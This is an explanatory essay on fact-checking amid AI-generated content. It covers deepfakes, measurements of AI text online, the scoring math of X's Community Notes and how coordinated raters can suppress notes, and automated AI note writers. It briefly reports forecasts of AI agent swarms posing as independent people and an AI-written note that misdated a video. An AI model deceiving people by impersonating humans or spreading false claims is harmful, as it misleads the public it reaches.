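# Publicly Funded and Civic Fact-Checking in the Age of AI-Generated Content

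## What fact-checking systems do and what AI changes

Fact-checking means testing a public claim against evidence and publishing the result. Magazines have long checked their own articles before printing them. Since the 2000s, a separate trade has grown up to check what other people say, first politicians and newspapers and then, increasingly, social media users. It produces rebuttals, which use evidence to answer specific false or misleading claims. Professional fact-checkers, organisations whose paid staff verify claims under published standards, write many of these. So do volunteers and verification desks at public broadcasters, which have a legal public-service duty and are funded largely by a licence fee, levy or public budget. On the social network X, users write short sourced comments, called community notes, that can appear under a misleading post. Automated accounts now write some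 of these notes.

All of these groups hope to protect information integrity, the condition in which people can find accurate information and tell where it comes from. Misinformation and disinformation both damage it. Cunliffe-Jones, O'Leary and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Generated Disinformation in the UK*, set out the definitions that most academics now accept. Misinformation is false or misleading information created and shared by people who do not know it is false. People who create and share disinformation know it is false, and mostly have a political or social aim. Scams, hoaxes and clickbait form a separate group because their makers want money or amusement. Disinformation becomes misinformation when someone who believes it passes it on.

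### One false message, five steps

In a hypothetical case, a family chat group receives a twenty-second video in which a health minister announces that people over seventy will have to pay for emergency treatment from next month. The minister never said this. Someone used AI to replace the voice and lip movements in footage of a real press conference. The video is a deepfake, which is a video, image or audio clip, altered or made with AI, that shows a real person doing or saying something they did not.

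The first step is to notice the claim. Outsiders can't see into a closed chat group, so a fact-checker depends on a family member forwarding the clip to a tip line or chatbot. On open networks, monitoring software and users' flags bring many claims to fact-checkers' attention. Fact-checkers must also choose which claims to check, since there are always more dubious ones than their staff can handle. The British charity Full Fact, whose output Cunliffe-Jones and colleagues studied, looks for claims that bear on current public debate, could hurt people's lives or have a wide reach. It also chooses some because they illustrate a common trick. The minister's clip would easily qualify. If somebody has already checked the claim, claim matching (recognising that a new message repeats an old claim) lets the fact-checker send out the existing rebuttal at once.

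Otherwise someone has to verify the claim, in this case by finding the original press conference and calling the ministry. Cunliffe-Jones and colleagues report that deepfake video is often easy to rebut because checkers can find the authentic footage. Audio alone is harder, partly because a skilled human impersonator might have made it. Proving that AI was used is a separate task, and the results are less certain. Of the 112 Full Fact articles in their dataset, 33 said without reservation that it was, and 13 more used words like "almost certainly". The most common evidence was a glitch, such as a soldier with three hands. Glitches are getting rarer, and checkers rely increasingly on SynthID, an invisible watermark that Google developed for AI-made media. Checkers don't strictly need to prove AI was used to rebut the minister's clip, because the full recording shows what the minister said.

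The third step, writing the answer, takes a few sentences and a link to that recording. An editor then decides whether to publish it in a newsroom. On X, the decision depends on raters, volunteers who judge whether a proposed note is helpful, and on a bridging algorithm, a scoring rule that favours notes supported by raters who usually disagree with each other. Plenty of work stops at this point. Full Fact, for example, does not publish every investigation and drops some that prove inconclusive.

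The last step is to deliver the rebuttal to people who saw the claim, and an article on a fact-checker's website does not reach the family group chat unless someone shares it there. *Misinformation in Taiwan* (Bui) describes a 2025 forum in Taipei where Tim Niven of the research group DoubleThink Lab argued that fact-checkers could no longer post a "long boring report" and hope for coverage. Delay makes the problem worse. *The Synthetic Media Shift* (Chrysidis, Papadopoulos and Papadopoulos, 2026) measured how long it took for someone to propose a first note for misleading posts on X. The median was 11.3 hours for AI-made video and 9.1 hours for real video with a false caption, and raters then still had to approve the note.

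### Who pays

Fact-checking is funded by taxes, licence fees, grants, contracts with platforms and donations, and volunteers do a good deal of it unpaid. A licence fee gives a broadcaster a fairly steady income, while a grant usually runs for a fixed term and a platform can decline to renew a contract. SEE Check, a network of fact-checkers in south-eastern Europe, for example, published its survey *State of disinformation* (2026) as part of a project funded by a European Commission grant.

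Several of the best-known systems receive little or no public money. X runs Community Notes, owns its software and sets its rules, while unpaid contributors write and rate the notes. Cofacts, a Taiwanese project in which volunteers answer questions about suspicious chat messages, relies mostly on donations. It grew out of g0v, a civic network of volunteers who build and run public-interest tools outside government and business.

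| System | Who runs it | What pays for it |
|---|---|---|
| X's Community Notes | X, a private company | Company money; unpaid writers and raters |
| AI note writers on X | X and the people who operate the accounts | Private money; unpaid raters |
| Meta's paid fact-checkers | Independent organisations | Platform contracts |
| Meta's user notes | Meta, a private company | Company money; unpaid users |
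| Cofacts | Volunteers | Mostly donations; unpaid labour |
| Election-time checking in Taiwan | Small non-profit groups; government agencies | Donations, grants and platform contracts; tax for the agencies |
| Broadcasters' verification desks | Public broadcasters | Licence fee, levy or public budget |
| Fact-checking networks in Europe and North America | Non-profits, newsrooms, universities | Grants, some of them public; donations; platform contracts |

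### What AI makes cheaper

Ten years ago, the forger of the minister's clip would have needed an impressionist and some skill in video editing. Now a consumer tool can do both jobs, and a chatbot can write the accompanying message in a dozen languages. Each version is worded a little differently, which makes the copies harder to match to one claim. *Is AI-generated disinformation a threat to democracy?*, an essay on generative AI and social media, argues that this lowers costs for bad actors but doesn't give them new capabilities. Distribution has become only partly cheaper, because software can run a thousand accounts but their posts still have to attract viewers.

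AI also saves fact-checkers money. It can scan broadcasts and posts for checkable claims, match repeats, draft the rebuttal and translate it. It can also do a growing share of the verification, since a model can search an archive for the original press conference much faster than a person can. Contributors on X already use AI this way. Chrysidis and colleagues found notes that link to an answer from Grok or ChatGPT as evidence. But when they tested specialised detectors and general vision models on real and AI-made images from X, performance fell over time as image generators improved.

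AI has helped both forgers and fact-checkers with searching and drafting. *Industrialized Deception (2026)*, a review of AI and misinformation, repeats an argument that checking has become prohibitively expensive compared with generating. That argument fits better for judgement that other people will trust. A forger can fail with ninety-nine clips and succeed with the hundredth, whereas a fact-checker who wrongly calls one genuine video a fake will struggle to regain readers' trust for a long time. Fact-checkers also depend on other people for some evidence, such as a ministry official who has to answer the phone. Readers accept a verdict partly because of who stands behind it, perhaps an editor who corrects mistakes in public or a group of raters who seldom agree. Producing more drafts does not add editors or raters, so the existing ones have more to read.

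### How much content is AI-made

Visokay, Pan and colleagues (2026) provide the best measurement of AI text on the web in *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content*. They sampled 5.1 million pages from Common Crawl, a public archive of the web, covering January 2019 to August 2026. Because AI detectors both raise false alarms and miss AI text, they combined two detectors and corrected the results. They estimated false alarms using pages from before 2022, when hardly any text came from language models, and missed AI text using labelled test sets. By August 2026, about 24% of pages contained text that AI had written or edited. The share was growing by 8.1 percentage points a year, up from 4.6 points in 2023 and 2024.

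Other estimates differ, mostly because they measure different things. *How Much of the Internet Is Written With AI?* (Bestvater, Smith and colleagues, 2026), a Pew Research Center study, found significant signs of AI authorship on only 10% of English-language pages in July 2026, but on more than a third of the pages that had appeared since ChatGPT's release. The study used a single detector and did not correct for its errors. Language does not explain the gap between 10% and 24%, because Visokay and colleagues found more AI text in English than in other languages. Among new English-language articles, the marketing firm Graphite puts the AI share at around half, and Axios' *AI hasn't overtaken human writers online* (2026) reports that it has stayed there since early 2025. All of these figures are far below a 2022 estimate by Europol, the EU's police agency, that 90% of online content would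 be AI-generated by 2026, cited in Axios' *AI writing hasn't overwhelmed the web yet* (2025).

AI-made text need not be false. Dolezal, Alam and colleagues (2026) estimated in *The Impact of AI-Generated Text on the Internet* that AI had written or helped to write 35% of new websites by mid-2025. They then tested whether factual errors were more common in months with more AI text and found no significant link, although most of the US adults they surveyed believed there was one. With 33 monthly samples, the test could easily have missed a modest decline in accuracy. Still, the result suggests that AI may so far have damaged people's confidence about where a text comes from more than it has damaged the average accuracy of text.

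There is no equivalent of Common Crawl for false content, so researchers count what fact-checkers and note writers chose to examine. The European Digital Media Observatory (EDMO), an EU-funded network, collects monthly figures from its member organisations. EDMO (2025) reported that 210 of 1,722 fact-checking articles in October 2025, or 12%, dealt with AI-made content, then a record. EDMO (2026) counted 252 of 1,605 in December, or 16%. The share fell three points between January and February 2026, to 17%. It also fell in April, which EDMO suggested might be explained by a quieter month for news and the closure of OpenAI's video app Sora, and in May. EDMO's *FIFA World Cup 2026* (2026) reported a rise to 15% in June (210 of 1,361), probably because of fake videos of football fans. The share has grown since 2025, but not steadily, because it varies with events and the tools available.

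Full Fact's numbers are higher. Confirmed or suspected AI content accounted for 24% of its fact checks between January 2025 and March 2026, and would have accounted for 8% a year earlier. The 24% figure relies partly on suspected cases, since few of the articles established with certainty that AI was used.

*Characterizing AI-Generated Misinformation on Social Media* (Drolsbach, Demirel and Pröllochs, 2025) examined 82,076 posts on X that had received a note with Helpful status, which makes the note visible to everyone. AI-made posts accounted for 7.33% of the total between January 2023 and January 2025. Chrysidis and colleagues, whose data run to January 2026, looked only at pictures and video but included notes that never became visible. They classified 16.3% of about 66,000 image posts and 12.8% of about 86,000 video posts as AI-made. Genuine material with a false caption, such as an old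 flood photograph given a new date and place, takes little effort to reuse and was far more common, at 60.2% of images and 75.6% of videos.

### Whether more supply means more harm

Some researchers doubt that the volume of false content matters very much. They argue that people could already find more falsehoods than they had time to read, so harm is limited by how many people want such material and whether it reaches them. The distribution of AI text on the web fits this view. In Visokay and colleagues' sample, about 79% of the growth in AI text came from the two least-linked groups of sites, such as those of roofing contractors and dog walkers.

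Simon and Altay (2025), in *Don't Panic (Yet)*, make the fullest case that AI fakes are unlikely to sway elections. They note that advertisers spent $1.35 billion on online campaign ads with Google and Meta in the 2024 US presidential race, and that such ads persuade few voters. They cite a meta-analysis of 40 field experiments that put the average effect of campaign contact and advertising on Americans' choices in general elections at zero. If well-funded professionals can hardly change votes, a cheap fake is unlikely to. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *We Looked at 78 Election Deepfakes* examines cases from the 2024 elections that WIRED magazine had collected worldwide. It found that half of the uses of AI were not deceptive, and that the deceptive ones would have been cheap to produce without AI.

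The opposing case is partly a forecast. *How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy (2025)* warns of large groups of AI agents that pose as independent people, create an appearance of broad agreement and flood journalists or politicians with abuse. This would challenge the strongest part of the sceptics' argument, since a swarm could imitate the friends and peers who normally make information credible. But *Automated Disinformation and Malicious AI Swarms (2026)*, which examines Mali and Ethiopia, still calls such swarms a "plausible near-future escalation".

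Drolsbach and colleagues found that AI-made misleading posts received about 12% more impressions than other misleading posts, after controlling for topic, account size and other factors. In Chrysidis and colleagues' data, AI-made images were 1.56 times as common among the most viral 1% of posts as among all the image posts they studied. Wider reach does not necessarily mean that more readers believed the posts. In Drolsbach and colleagues' study, 77% of the AI-made posts were rated low in believability, compared with 62% of other misleading posts. These ratings came from a language model, with human coders checking samples, so they are only indirect evidence of what readers thought.

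Much of the disagreement arises because people have different harms in mind. The sceptics' best data concern votes in democracies, and their election cases end in 2024, before the release of the video generators Sora 2 and Veo 3.1. These data are weak evidence about scams or riots, where a few hundred believers may be enough to cause harm. Cunliffe-Jones and colleagues favour neither general alarm nor general dismissal. They judged that 66 of their 112 items had little or no potential to cause specific harm, in 24 cases because too few people believed the claim. The other 46 had that potential, in fields that included social unrest, fraud and health. These judgements come from a risk model, not from observed injuries, but the idea that particular falsehoods do harm in particular circumstances fits the available evidence better than either general view.

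Research on persuasion applies to rebuttals too. Simon and Altay note that fact-checks reliably reduce false beliefs but have a negligible effect on how people feel about candidates or intend to vote. It would therefore be fairer to judge a rebuttal of the minister's clip by whether the family learns that emergency care is still free than by its effect on the minister's popularity.

Demand for false stories often has ordinary causes. At the Taipei forum, the researcher Mei-Chun Lee said that people often pass them on because they care about one another's health and safety. Removing one fake doesn't remove that worry. Even when fakes have little effect on voters, they still create work for fact-checkers. According to Bui's account, Hui-An Ho of the Taiwan FactCheck Center told the same forum that the island's mostly small fact-checking groups struggle with the volume whenever an election or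 referendum approaches. Four of them had begun to draw up a joint procedure for disasters and military conflict to avoid repeating each other's work.

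## X's Community Notes: how ratings decide what readers see

Twitter, as X was then called, began testing Community Notes in January 2021 under the name Birdwatch. It made notes rated helpful visible to all users in the United States on 6 October 2022 and to the rest of the world on 11 December. X publishes the algorithm and the ratings, so researchers can rerun the algorithm and measure what happens to a post after a note appears under it.

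### From proposed note to visible note

If someone posts the clip of the health minister on X, only some users can answer it with a note. *From Birdwatch to Community Notes, from Twitter to X* (Mohammadi, Chinichian and colleagues, 2026) reports that contributors need six months of activity on X, a verified phone number and a clean record under the platform's rules. New contributors can only rate notes. Their score goes up when their rating of a note matches its eventual status and down when it doesn't, and at a score of 5 they can write notes. This rewards careful rating but also gives newcomers some reason to guess how everyone else will vote. Ordinary users can request a note, and if enough do, X alerts writers with a good record.

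A contributor now writes two sentences about the clip and links to the full press conference. Only other contributors can see this draft. They rate it "helpful", "somewhat helpful" or "not helpful", which the algorithm counts as 1, 0.5 and 0. The note has the status "Needs More Ratings" until it receives at least five ratings and a score high or low enough to change that status. According to *Needs More Ratings* (Laprevotte, 2026), X recalculates scores every hour, holds a passing note for roughly 30 to 60 minutes, and then displays it under the post. The status can still change until two weeks after the note's creation, when it locks.

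A note with a low score gets the status "Currently Rated Not Helpful." According to *Auditing the Auditors* (2026), this can count against the note's writer and any raters who marked it as helpful.

Under Twitter's first rule, a note qualified if at least 84% of its ratings were helpful. A group that shared one political outlook, or an organised campaign, could meet that standard without anyone else's agreement. *Birdwatch* (Wojcik, Hilgard and colleagues, 2022) describes the bridging algorithm that Twitter adopted instead. In a survey of 7,387 Twitter users, people who saw notes chosen by the bridging algorithm were 41% less likely to agree with the misleading post than people who saw no note, compared with 22% for notes chosen by the 84% rule. Republicans found the bridging algorithm's notes more helpful by about ten percentage points, and Democrats by about three. The researchers worked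 at Twitter and used this survey to choose among several candidate algorithms, which tends to exaggerate the winner's performance. A later survey of 15,935 users found a 26% reduction in agreement, which is probably the safer figure.

### The scoring model

The algorithm tries to predict how each rater will rate each note:

predicted rating = overall mean + rater's generosity + note's helpfulness + (rater's viewpoint × note's viewpoint)

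The overall mean is raters' general tendency to mark notes as helpful, and a rater's generosity is how far that person's own tendency is above or below the mean. *Algorithmic Intervention Decreases Polarization in Content Moderation* (2026) calls these two terms "General Mood" and "Contributor Friendliness". The rater's viewpoint and the note each have a position on the same line, represented by a positive or negative number. The two numbers are multiplied, so the predicted rating goes up if their signs match and down if they differ. The note's helpfulness is the approval that the other terms can't explain, and X compares this score with its threshold.

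The program estimates each rater's viewpoint from the ratings, without any labels for who leans left or right. The ratings form a mostly empty table with a row for each rater and a column for each note, now about 1.5 million raters and 3 million notes. The program adjusts all the terms together until its predictions come as close as possible to the real ratings. People who tend to approve of the same notes end up with similar viewpoint numbers. In the United States these numbers roughly follow party politics, though the formula doesn't require that.

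X gives each rater and each note only one viewpoint number. *Two Fault Lines* (2026) quotes the company's reason as "to avoid overfitting", which means mistaking accidents in thin data for real patterns. X expects to add dimensions as the data grow. Until then, the bridging test works best for disagreements that follow the main divide. Two groups that disagree about something else, such as a war abroad or a national language, may have similar viewpoint numbers, so the algorithm learns less than it should from whether they agree.

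The viewpoint term absorbs one-sided support, as a made-up example shows. Suppose every rater of the note on the minister's clip has a viewpoint of either +1 or −1, and the overall mean and the raters' generosity together predict a rating of 0.5. If both sides mark the note helpful, each rating is 0.5 higher than predicted. Giving the note a viewpoint can't account for this, because any value that raises the prediction for one side lowers it equally for the other, so the note's helpfulness has to rise. But if the +1 side marks the note helpful and the −1 side marks it not helpful, the first group's ratings are 0.5 above the prediction and the second group's are 0.5 below. A viewpoint of 0.5 for the note then explains every rating exactly, and its helpfulness stays at zero.

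If only raters on the +1 side rate the note, their approval could mean that the note is good or that it suits their side, and there is no way to tell which from the ratings alone. Wojcik and colleagues designed the model to favor the second explanation. While fitting the model, the program applies a penalty for large values, and the penalty on helpfulness (0.15 times its square) is five times the penalty on viewpoint (0.03 times its square). The program therefore keeps the total penalty lowest by assigning five sixths of the extra 0.5 to viewpoint and one sixth to helpfulness. The note's helpfulness comes out at no more than about 0.08, however many raters from the +1 side approve. The effect is weaker for raters nearer the middle of the line.

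A note needs a helpfulness score of at least 0.40 to be rated "Helpful". Wojcik and colleagues put the threshold for "Not Helpful" at −0.08, while *Auditing the Auditors* gives −0.05. Notes that score in between stay at "Needs More Ratings". According to Laprevotte, a "Helpful" note must also have a viewpoint score between −0.5 and 0.5, and its helpful ratings must outnumber its unhelpful ones by a minimum margin. *Consensus Stability of Community Notes on X* (2026) treats the viewpoint score as a measure of how polarised a note's ratings are, which explains why X would want to limit it.

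The original version fitted the model twice. After the first pass, it dropped raters whose early ratings had matched the provisional results less than 66% of the time, as well as writers whose notes had done badly. These filters removed roughly half of the raters. They kept out vandals, but they could also exclude raters who honestly and repeatedly disagreed with the consensus, because the two groups' ratings would have looked much the same.

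### How many ratings a note needs

The heavy penalty on helpfulness has a second effect, which is to hold back notes with few ratings. Laprevotte works out its size. Call the gap between a real rating and what the model would predict without the helpfulness term a residual. For a note with k ratings:

helpfulness = average residual × k / (k + 8.97)

This is equivalent to starting every note with about nine imaginary ratings whose residual is zero. They matter most at first and less as real ratings arrive. Statisticians call this shrinkage because it pulls estimates based on little evidence towards zero.

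| Average residual | Score after 9 ratings | After 18 | After 36 | Ratings needed to reach 0.40 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0.40 | 0.53 | 0.64 | 9 |
| 0.6 | 0.30 | 0.40 | 0.48 | 18 |
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.33 | 0.40 | 36 |
| 0.4 | 0.20 | 0.27 | 0.32 | never reaches it |

A note that raters like a lot therefore needs nine ratings, and one they like moderately needs 36. The official minimum of five ratings is practically never enough under this formula, because the average residual would have to be 1.12, which is more than the distance between "not helpful" and "helpful".

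An extra supporting rating can lower a note's score. The note with nine ratings and an average residual of 0.8 has residuals totaling 7.2, and 7.2 divided by 17.97 is 0.401, just over the 0.40 threshold. A tenth rater, who marks almost everything as helpful, then marks this note helpful too. The model predicted 0.7 for this person, so the rating of 1 adds a residual of only 0.3. The score falls to 7.5 divided by 18.97, or 0.395, which is below the threshold. Any supporting rating with a residual under 0.40 lowers a borderline note's score in this way. According to Laprevotte, a supporting rating can also lower the score if the new rater's viewpoint matches the note's, because the model may then attribute more of the earlier support to that viewpoint and less to the helpfulness term.

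Caution is reasonable when a note has few ratings, since five friends could otherwise publish one, but many notes never get the additional ratings they need. Laprevotte examined 529,847 notes that met all the main requirements except the score of 0.40. About a third (178,783) had an average residual high enough to pass eventually if similar ratings kept arriving. Of those old enough to have a complete record, 44% received no further ratings from established raters after their first day, and 69% received none after the third day.

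According to a public comment to the Oversight Board (2025), the body that reviews Meta's content decisions, criticism of slow notes prompted X to pilot a new scoring method in November 2025. Laprevotte describes it as a second model that can publish notes with fewer ratings after the core model has assessed them. The figures in the table therefore describe the core model, and some notes now reach readers through the second model.

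### "Helpful" and "accurate"

The formula measures agreement among people who usually disagree, and it has no term for accuracy. Studies can test whether such agreement tracks accuracy, but the answer depends on how strictly they check.

In a 2024 study in the medical journal *JAMA* that Laprevotte cites, Matthew Allen and colleagues had medical professionals assess notes about COVID-19 vaccines, and the professionals judged about 98% of them accurate. Mohammadi and colleagues, reviewing the wider literature, report that contributors' verdicts often agree with those of professional fact-checkers. So on topics with plenty of good sources, published notes are seldom outright false.

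Wu, Fu and colleagues (2025) applied a stricter test in *Beyond the Crowd*. They selected 634 notes with Helpful status and links to evidence from a set of 30,791 English-language notes on health. A language model, GPT-4.1, then checked whether each note's linked source was relevant to the claim and whether the note represented it faithfully. About 89% passed the relevance check, and 75% passed both. Two human experts examined the 89 notes that had relevant sources but misrepresented them. They found claims that the source did not support, distorted or selective readings, and conclusions that went beyond the evidence.

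One of the failed notes answered a post that cited the American Heart Association to claim that 90% of vaccinated people now had an irreversible heart condition. The note's conclusion was right, but it linked to a general page by the association about heart disease, which did not mention vaccines. Cases like this explain how 98% of notes on one health topic can be accurate while a quarter of health notes fail a check on their sources. Readers who click on such links can't confirm what the notes say, which is a weakness in the system.

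Wu and colleagues conclude that raters mistake fluent writing for factual rigour. That is plausible, but they did not observe anyone rating, and the cause may instead be that few raters open the links. Their 75% figure also depends on an AI judge. The experts reviewed some of the notes that failed but none that passed, so the true figure could be somewhat higher or lower.

Accurate notes also fail to become visible. Mohammadi and colleagues cite a 2024 report by the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, which found that users never saw 74% of the accurate notes on misleading posts about that year's US presidential election. They also cite Bouchaud and Ramaciotti, who found that accurate notes are less likely to reach Helpful status when the subject is polarising. This follows from the design, because the algorithm shows a note only if raters on both sides find it helpful.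 Supporters of the opposition may not want to rate the note on the minister's clip as helpful, even though the full recording settles the matter.

### What notes do to the spread of a post

Twitter ran a randomised experiment, the strongest design for testing whether notes affect sharing. Wojcik and colleagues report that users who saw notes on posts were 25 to 34% less likely to like or repost them than users who saw the same posts without notes.

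Later researchers could not randomise as the company could, so they compared posts. Chuai, Pilarski and colleagues (2024), in *Community-based fact-checking reduces the spread of misleading posts on social media*, collected minute-by-minute repost counts for 237,677 posts with proposed notes. They matched posts that had a visible note with posts that did not, using features such as follower count and topic. Reposting followed the same course in both groups until the note appeared, after which reposts of the noted posts fell by 62% relative to the others. The drop was 39% in the first hour and reached 68% by the twelfth. Slaughter and colleagues (2025) compared each noted post with a weighted mix of posts without notes and estimated that reposts fell by 46%. These figures may be higher than Twitter's own partly because preventing one repost also prevents the further reposts it would have led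 to.

Chuai, Pilarski and colleagues also found that users were more likely to delete their posts after a note appeared. They compared posts whose notes had scored just above 0.40 with posts whose notes had scored just below it, which should be otherwise similar. The odds of deletion were about twice as high for the posts with the higher-scoring notes. Notes affected reposts somewhat less when the post was about politics, health or the economy, or when the user had many followers.

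An earlier study of the whole programme had much less encouraging results. In *Did the Roll-Out of Community Notes Reduce Engagement With Misinformation on X/Twitter?*, Chuai, Tian and colleagues (2023) used the two launch dates in late 2022 as a natural experiment. Before October 2022, notes could already reach Helpful status, but only pilot members saw them. If visible notes reduced sharing, then sharing of posts with helpful notes should have fallen after the launches, relative to posts without them. The team analysed 30,267 English-language posts and found no evidence of a reduction in reposts or likes.

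Timing accounts for most of the difference between these findings. Half of the reposts that a post collects in its first 36 hours arrive within about six hours. In the 2024 data, only 13.5% of helpful notes appeared before that halfway point, and the median note became visible 18.1 hours after the post. If a post would have collected 1,000 reposts, a note that arrives after 800 and cuts the remaining 200 by 62% prevents 124 reposts, or about 12% of the total. The same note arriving after 100 reposts would prevent 558. Chuai, Pilarski and colleagues estimated that notes reduced total reposts by 15.3% with the actual delays, and would have reduced them by 53.1% if every note had appeared two hours after the post.

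Notes also had less effect in the early months, the period the roll-out study covers. They cut subsequent reposts by about 25% in each of the first two months after the US launch, compared with around 70% by mid-2024. A 25% cut late in a post's life changes its total reposts by only a few per cent, which a study of this kind could easily miss. The finding of no effect in 2022 and 2023 is therefore weak evidence about notes today.

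Most posts with a proposed note never display one. Chuai, Pilarski and colleagues found that 10.1% of proposed notes reached the public. Laprevotte puts the current share at 9%, and in Wu and colleagues' health data, 87.9% of notes never left "Needs More Ratings". Some of the unpublished notes deserved to stay hidden, since contributors often propose more than one note for the same post and some notes are wrong. Columbia Journalism Review's *X Is Using AI Fact-Checkers* (2025) describes an AI-written note from October 2025 that misdated a video of a protest in Boston. Raters never approved it, but screenshots of it spread anyway. Duplicates explain only a little of the low publication rate, because De and colleagues, whose work Mohammadi and colleagues review, found that 91% of posts with at least one proposed note never had a visible one.

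These numbers suggest that notes have a small effect on the platform as a whole. About 15% of the posts in the 2024 data had a visible note. If notes reduced total reposts of those posts by about 15%, then reposts of all the posts that contributors had flagged fell by roughly 2 to 4%, allowing for the greater popularity of noted posts. This rough calculation leaves out misleading posts that nobody flagged. It also leaves out the benefit to people who read the notes and learn that the minister never announced a charge, even if the clip has already spread.

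In Wu and colleagues' health data, the median wait for a first note was 10.4 hours, and the first verdict came another 7.2 hours later. A faster scoring rule can shorten only the wait between the note and the verdict.

### Coordinated raters

Requiring agreement from both sides gives each side something like a veto. A well-organised group can block a note without outvoting everyone else, by making the note look divisive or keeping its score just below 0.40. Truong and colleagues (2025) ran the algorithm on more than 15,000 simulated sets of ratings. According to Laprevotte's summary, a coordinated minority of 5 to 20% of raters could suppress helpful notes that it targeted. Mohammadi and colleagues note that, in the same study, ordinary bias, such as marking down notes by people from the other political camp, had a similar effect without any coordination.

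Simulations show what is possible but not how often it happens. At least one real case fits the pattern. Columbia Journalism Review's *As tech companies further embrace community notes* describes a note that corrected a false story about Jacqueline Kennedy and reached Helpful status in about three hours. The account behind the story, Shadow of Ezra, then asked the more than 160,000 subscribers to its Telegram channel to rate the note as not helpful. After about 24 hours, the note went back to "Needs More Ratings". Researchers at the Tow Center, a journalism institute at Columbia University, found at least twenty other such requests on this channel or another one.

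The campaign may not have been the cause, since a note can also lose its status when more people happen to rate it. But Chuai, Pilarski and colleagues found that notes with Helpful status usually keep it, which makes coincidence less likely. The system's openness lets researchers audit it, but also lets a campaign see which notes are close to the threshold for Helpful status.

### Publishing by precedent

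Laprevotte proposed a different publication rule in November 2026. It keeps the existing model's estimates of how generous raters are and which side of the line they are on, but does not use the model's scores for notes. Instead, it compares the ratings behind a new note with those behind notes X has already published.

The rule uses four measurements for each side of the viewpoint line, eight in total: how much support the note has, how much opposition, how many people have rated it, and how many of those people sit far from the centre. Support and opposition are relative to each rater's usual generosity, with a cap so that no single rating counts for too much. A new note beats an earlier one if it is at least as strong on all eight measurements, so overwhelming support from one side can't make up for missing support from the other.

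The rule publishes a note only if it beats at least five notes that earned Helpful status and no note with "Not Helpful" status beats it. The note also needs total support equal to at least about eight typical ratings. It must then pass all of these tests again after the program adds one imaginary rating of maximum opposition to either side. The earlier notes can be on any subject, so the note about the minister could qualify because raters back it at least as strongly as they once backed notes on football transfers and vaccine trials.

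The rule adds up support instead of averaging it, so another supporting rating can never cause a note to fail, as long as the estimates of the raters stay fixed. A note also no longer has to wait for enough ratings to outweigh the nine imaginary ones.

Laprevotte tested the rule on past data, using notes written before 10 November 2025 as precedents and replaying the ratings of 857,256 later notes in their original order. X had published 91,670 of these later notes. The new rule would have published 105,019, including 75.4% of those X published and 35,945 that X had left hidden. For notes published by both, the rule was a median of 0.9 hours faster, even after allowing for X's processing time. The average lead was 9.3 hours because X took a very long time to publish some notes.

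To judge the quality of the added notes, Laprevotte used ratings that X collects by showing notes to randomly chosen contributors, who are less likely to have a stake in the subject. These contributors' ratings were helpful 85.8% of the time for the added notes, compared with 86.5% for notes that only X published and 90.8% for all notes X published. The added notes look about as good as X's more contestable choices and somewhat worse than its average. Like other raters, these contributors judged helpfulness, so the test can't show whether the added notes are accurate. The rule also treats the ratings behind any badly sourced note X published in the past as a valid precedent.

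More fundamentally, a replay cannot show how people would have reacted to the notes that X kept hidden. Once a note becomes visible, many more people see it, some of them rate it, and the post's author may complain or organise against it. Even the available ratings give some reason for caution. Of the added notes that the rule approved before their status locked, 34% no longer met its conditions by the time they locked. Laprevotte suggests rechecking the additions until they lock, which would leave 22,351 of them, with a helpful share of 91%. However, readers would already have seen notes that later disappeared.

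The rule also makes notes harder to suppress but easier to push into view. In Laprevotte's simulations, adding it to X's core model reduced the share of targeted notes that a single established account could suppress from 24.4% to 5.6%, but raised the share of pending notes that five such accounts could push into view from 4.0% to 17.7%. An extra safeguard lowers the 17.7% to 11.9%, but also removes almost half the added notes and most of the gain in speed.

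## AI-written notes on X

Until September 2025, volunteers researched and wrote every note. X then began admitting AI note writers, which are automated accounts that propose notes for human raters to judge. By May 2026, these accounts were writing about half of the notes that ordinary users saw. X bears most of the cost because its own staff run the busiest accounts. Outside developers pay for theirs, and the raters are still unpaid.

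The R Street Institute, in *AI Writers on Community Notes*, counted 93 AI notes in September 2025 and 8,109 in February 2026. Mantzarlis (2025), in *An AI bot is now the top contributor to Community Notes*, reported that an account X had randomly named Zesty Walnut Grackle had proposed 1,143 notes since the start of September, more than twice as many as any other contributor, and that 174 of them had reached Helpful status. According to Columbia Journalism Review, the same account wrote the misdated note about a protest in Boston.

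Indicator, a publication that covers digital deception, put the AI share of helpful notes at 11% in December 2025 and about 18% in early January. It found that eight accounts wrote 50.3% of helpful notes in the first three weeks of May. In its running count, *Helpful Community Notes on X, by type of author*, the AI share peaked at 58.8% on 5 May. That count includes collaborative notes, which X launched in February 2026. When an existing contributor requests a note, an AI model now drafts it, and other contributors rate it and suggest changes, according to Engadget's *X's latest Community Notes experiment allows AI to write the first draft*. *How Human Feedback Shapes AI-generated Community Notes* (2026) found that these suggestions improve the drafts, but that collaborative notes reach Helpful status less often than notes by people or AI alone, largely because few people join in.

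Six AI accounts run by X wrote 55% of all helpful notes in September 2026, the latest month available, according to DiResta (2026), in *Briefing*. Including other developers' accounts would make the total AI share slightly higher.

### Admission and quota

Miller, Baxter and colleagues (2026), in *Community-Driven API and AI Writer Design for Openly Scaling Community Notes*, set out the rules. They work on Community Notes at SpaceXAI, the company behind X. A developer needs an X account with a verified email address and phone number that is not already a contributor's account. The developer's program collects candidate posts through an interface and sends back notes, which at first nobody rates. X applies three automatic checks to the 50 most recent of these test notes:

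- At least 95% must have links that open.
- At least 98% must pass a classifier that looks for harassment and abuse.
- The notes must do well enough on ClaimOpinion, a small language model that predicts whether raters will find a note helpful, based on whether it addresses the post's claims without adding opinion. At least 30% must score above the level that the weakest fifth of helpful notes fall below, and no more than 30% may score below the level of the weakest twentieth.

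These checks catch dead links, insults and rants, but they don't test whether the linked page supports the note. Of the 65 accounts that started the process, 32 went on to publish notes for rating, and 19 of those were still active in June 2026. Only five failed the ClaimOpinion check. Most of the others either never sent 50 notes, or passed and then published nothing.

After admission, an account's daily quota depends on its hit rate, which is the number of helpful notes minus the number of unhelpful ones, divided by all the notes that count. If an account has 15 helpful notes, 5 unhelpful ones and 80 undecided ones, its hit rate is (15 − 5) / 100, or 10%, and it can propose 50 notes a day. The quota rises faster than the hit rate:

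| Hit rate | Notes allowed per day |
|---|---|
| 5% | 15 |
| 10% | 50 |
| 15% | 200 |
| 20% or more | 500 |

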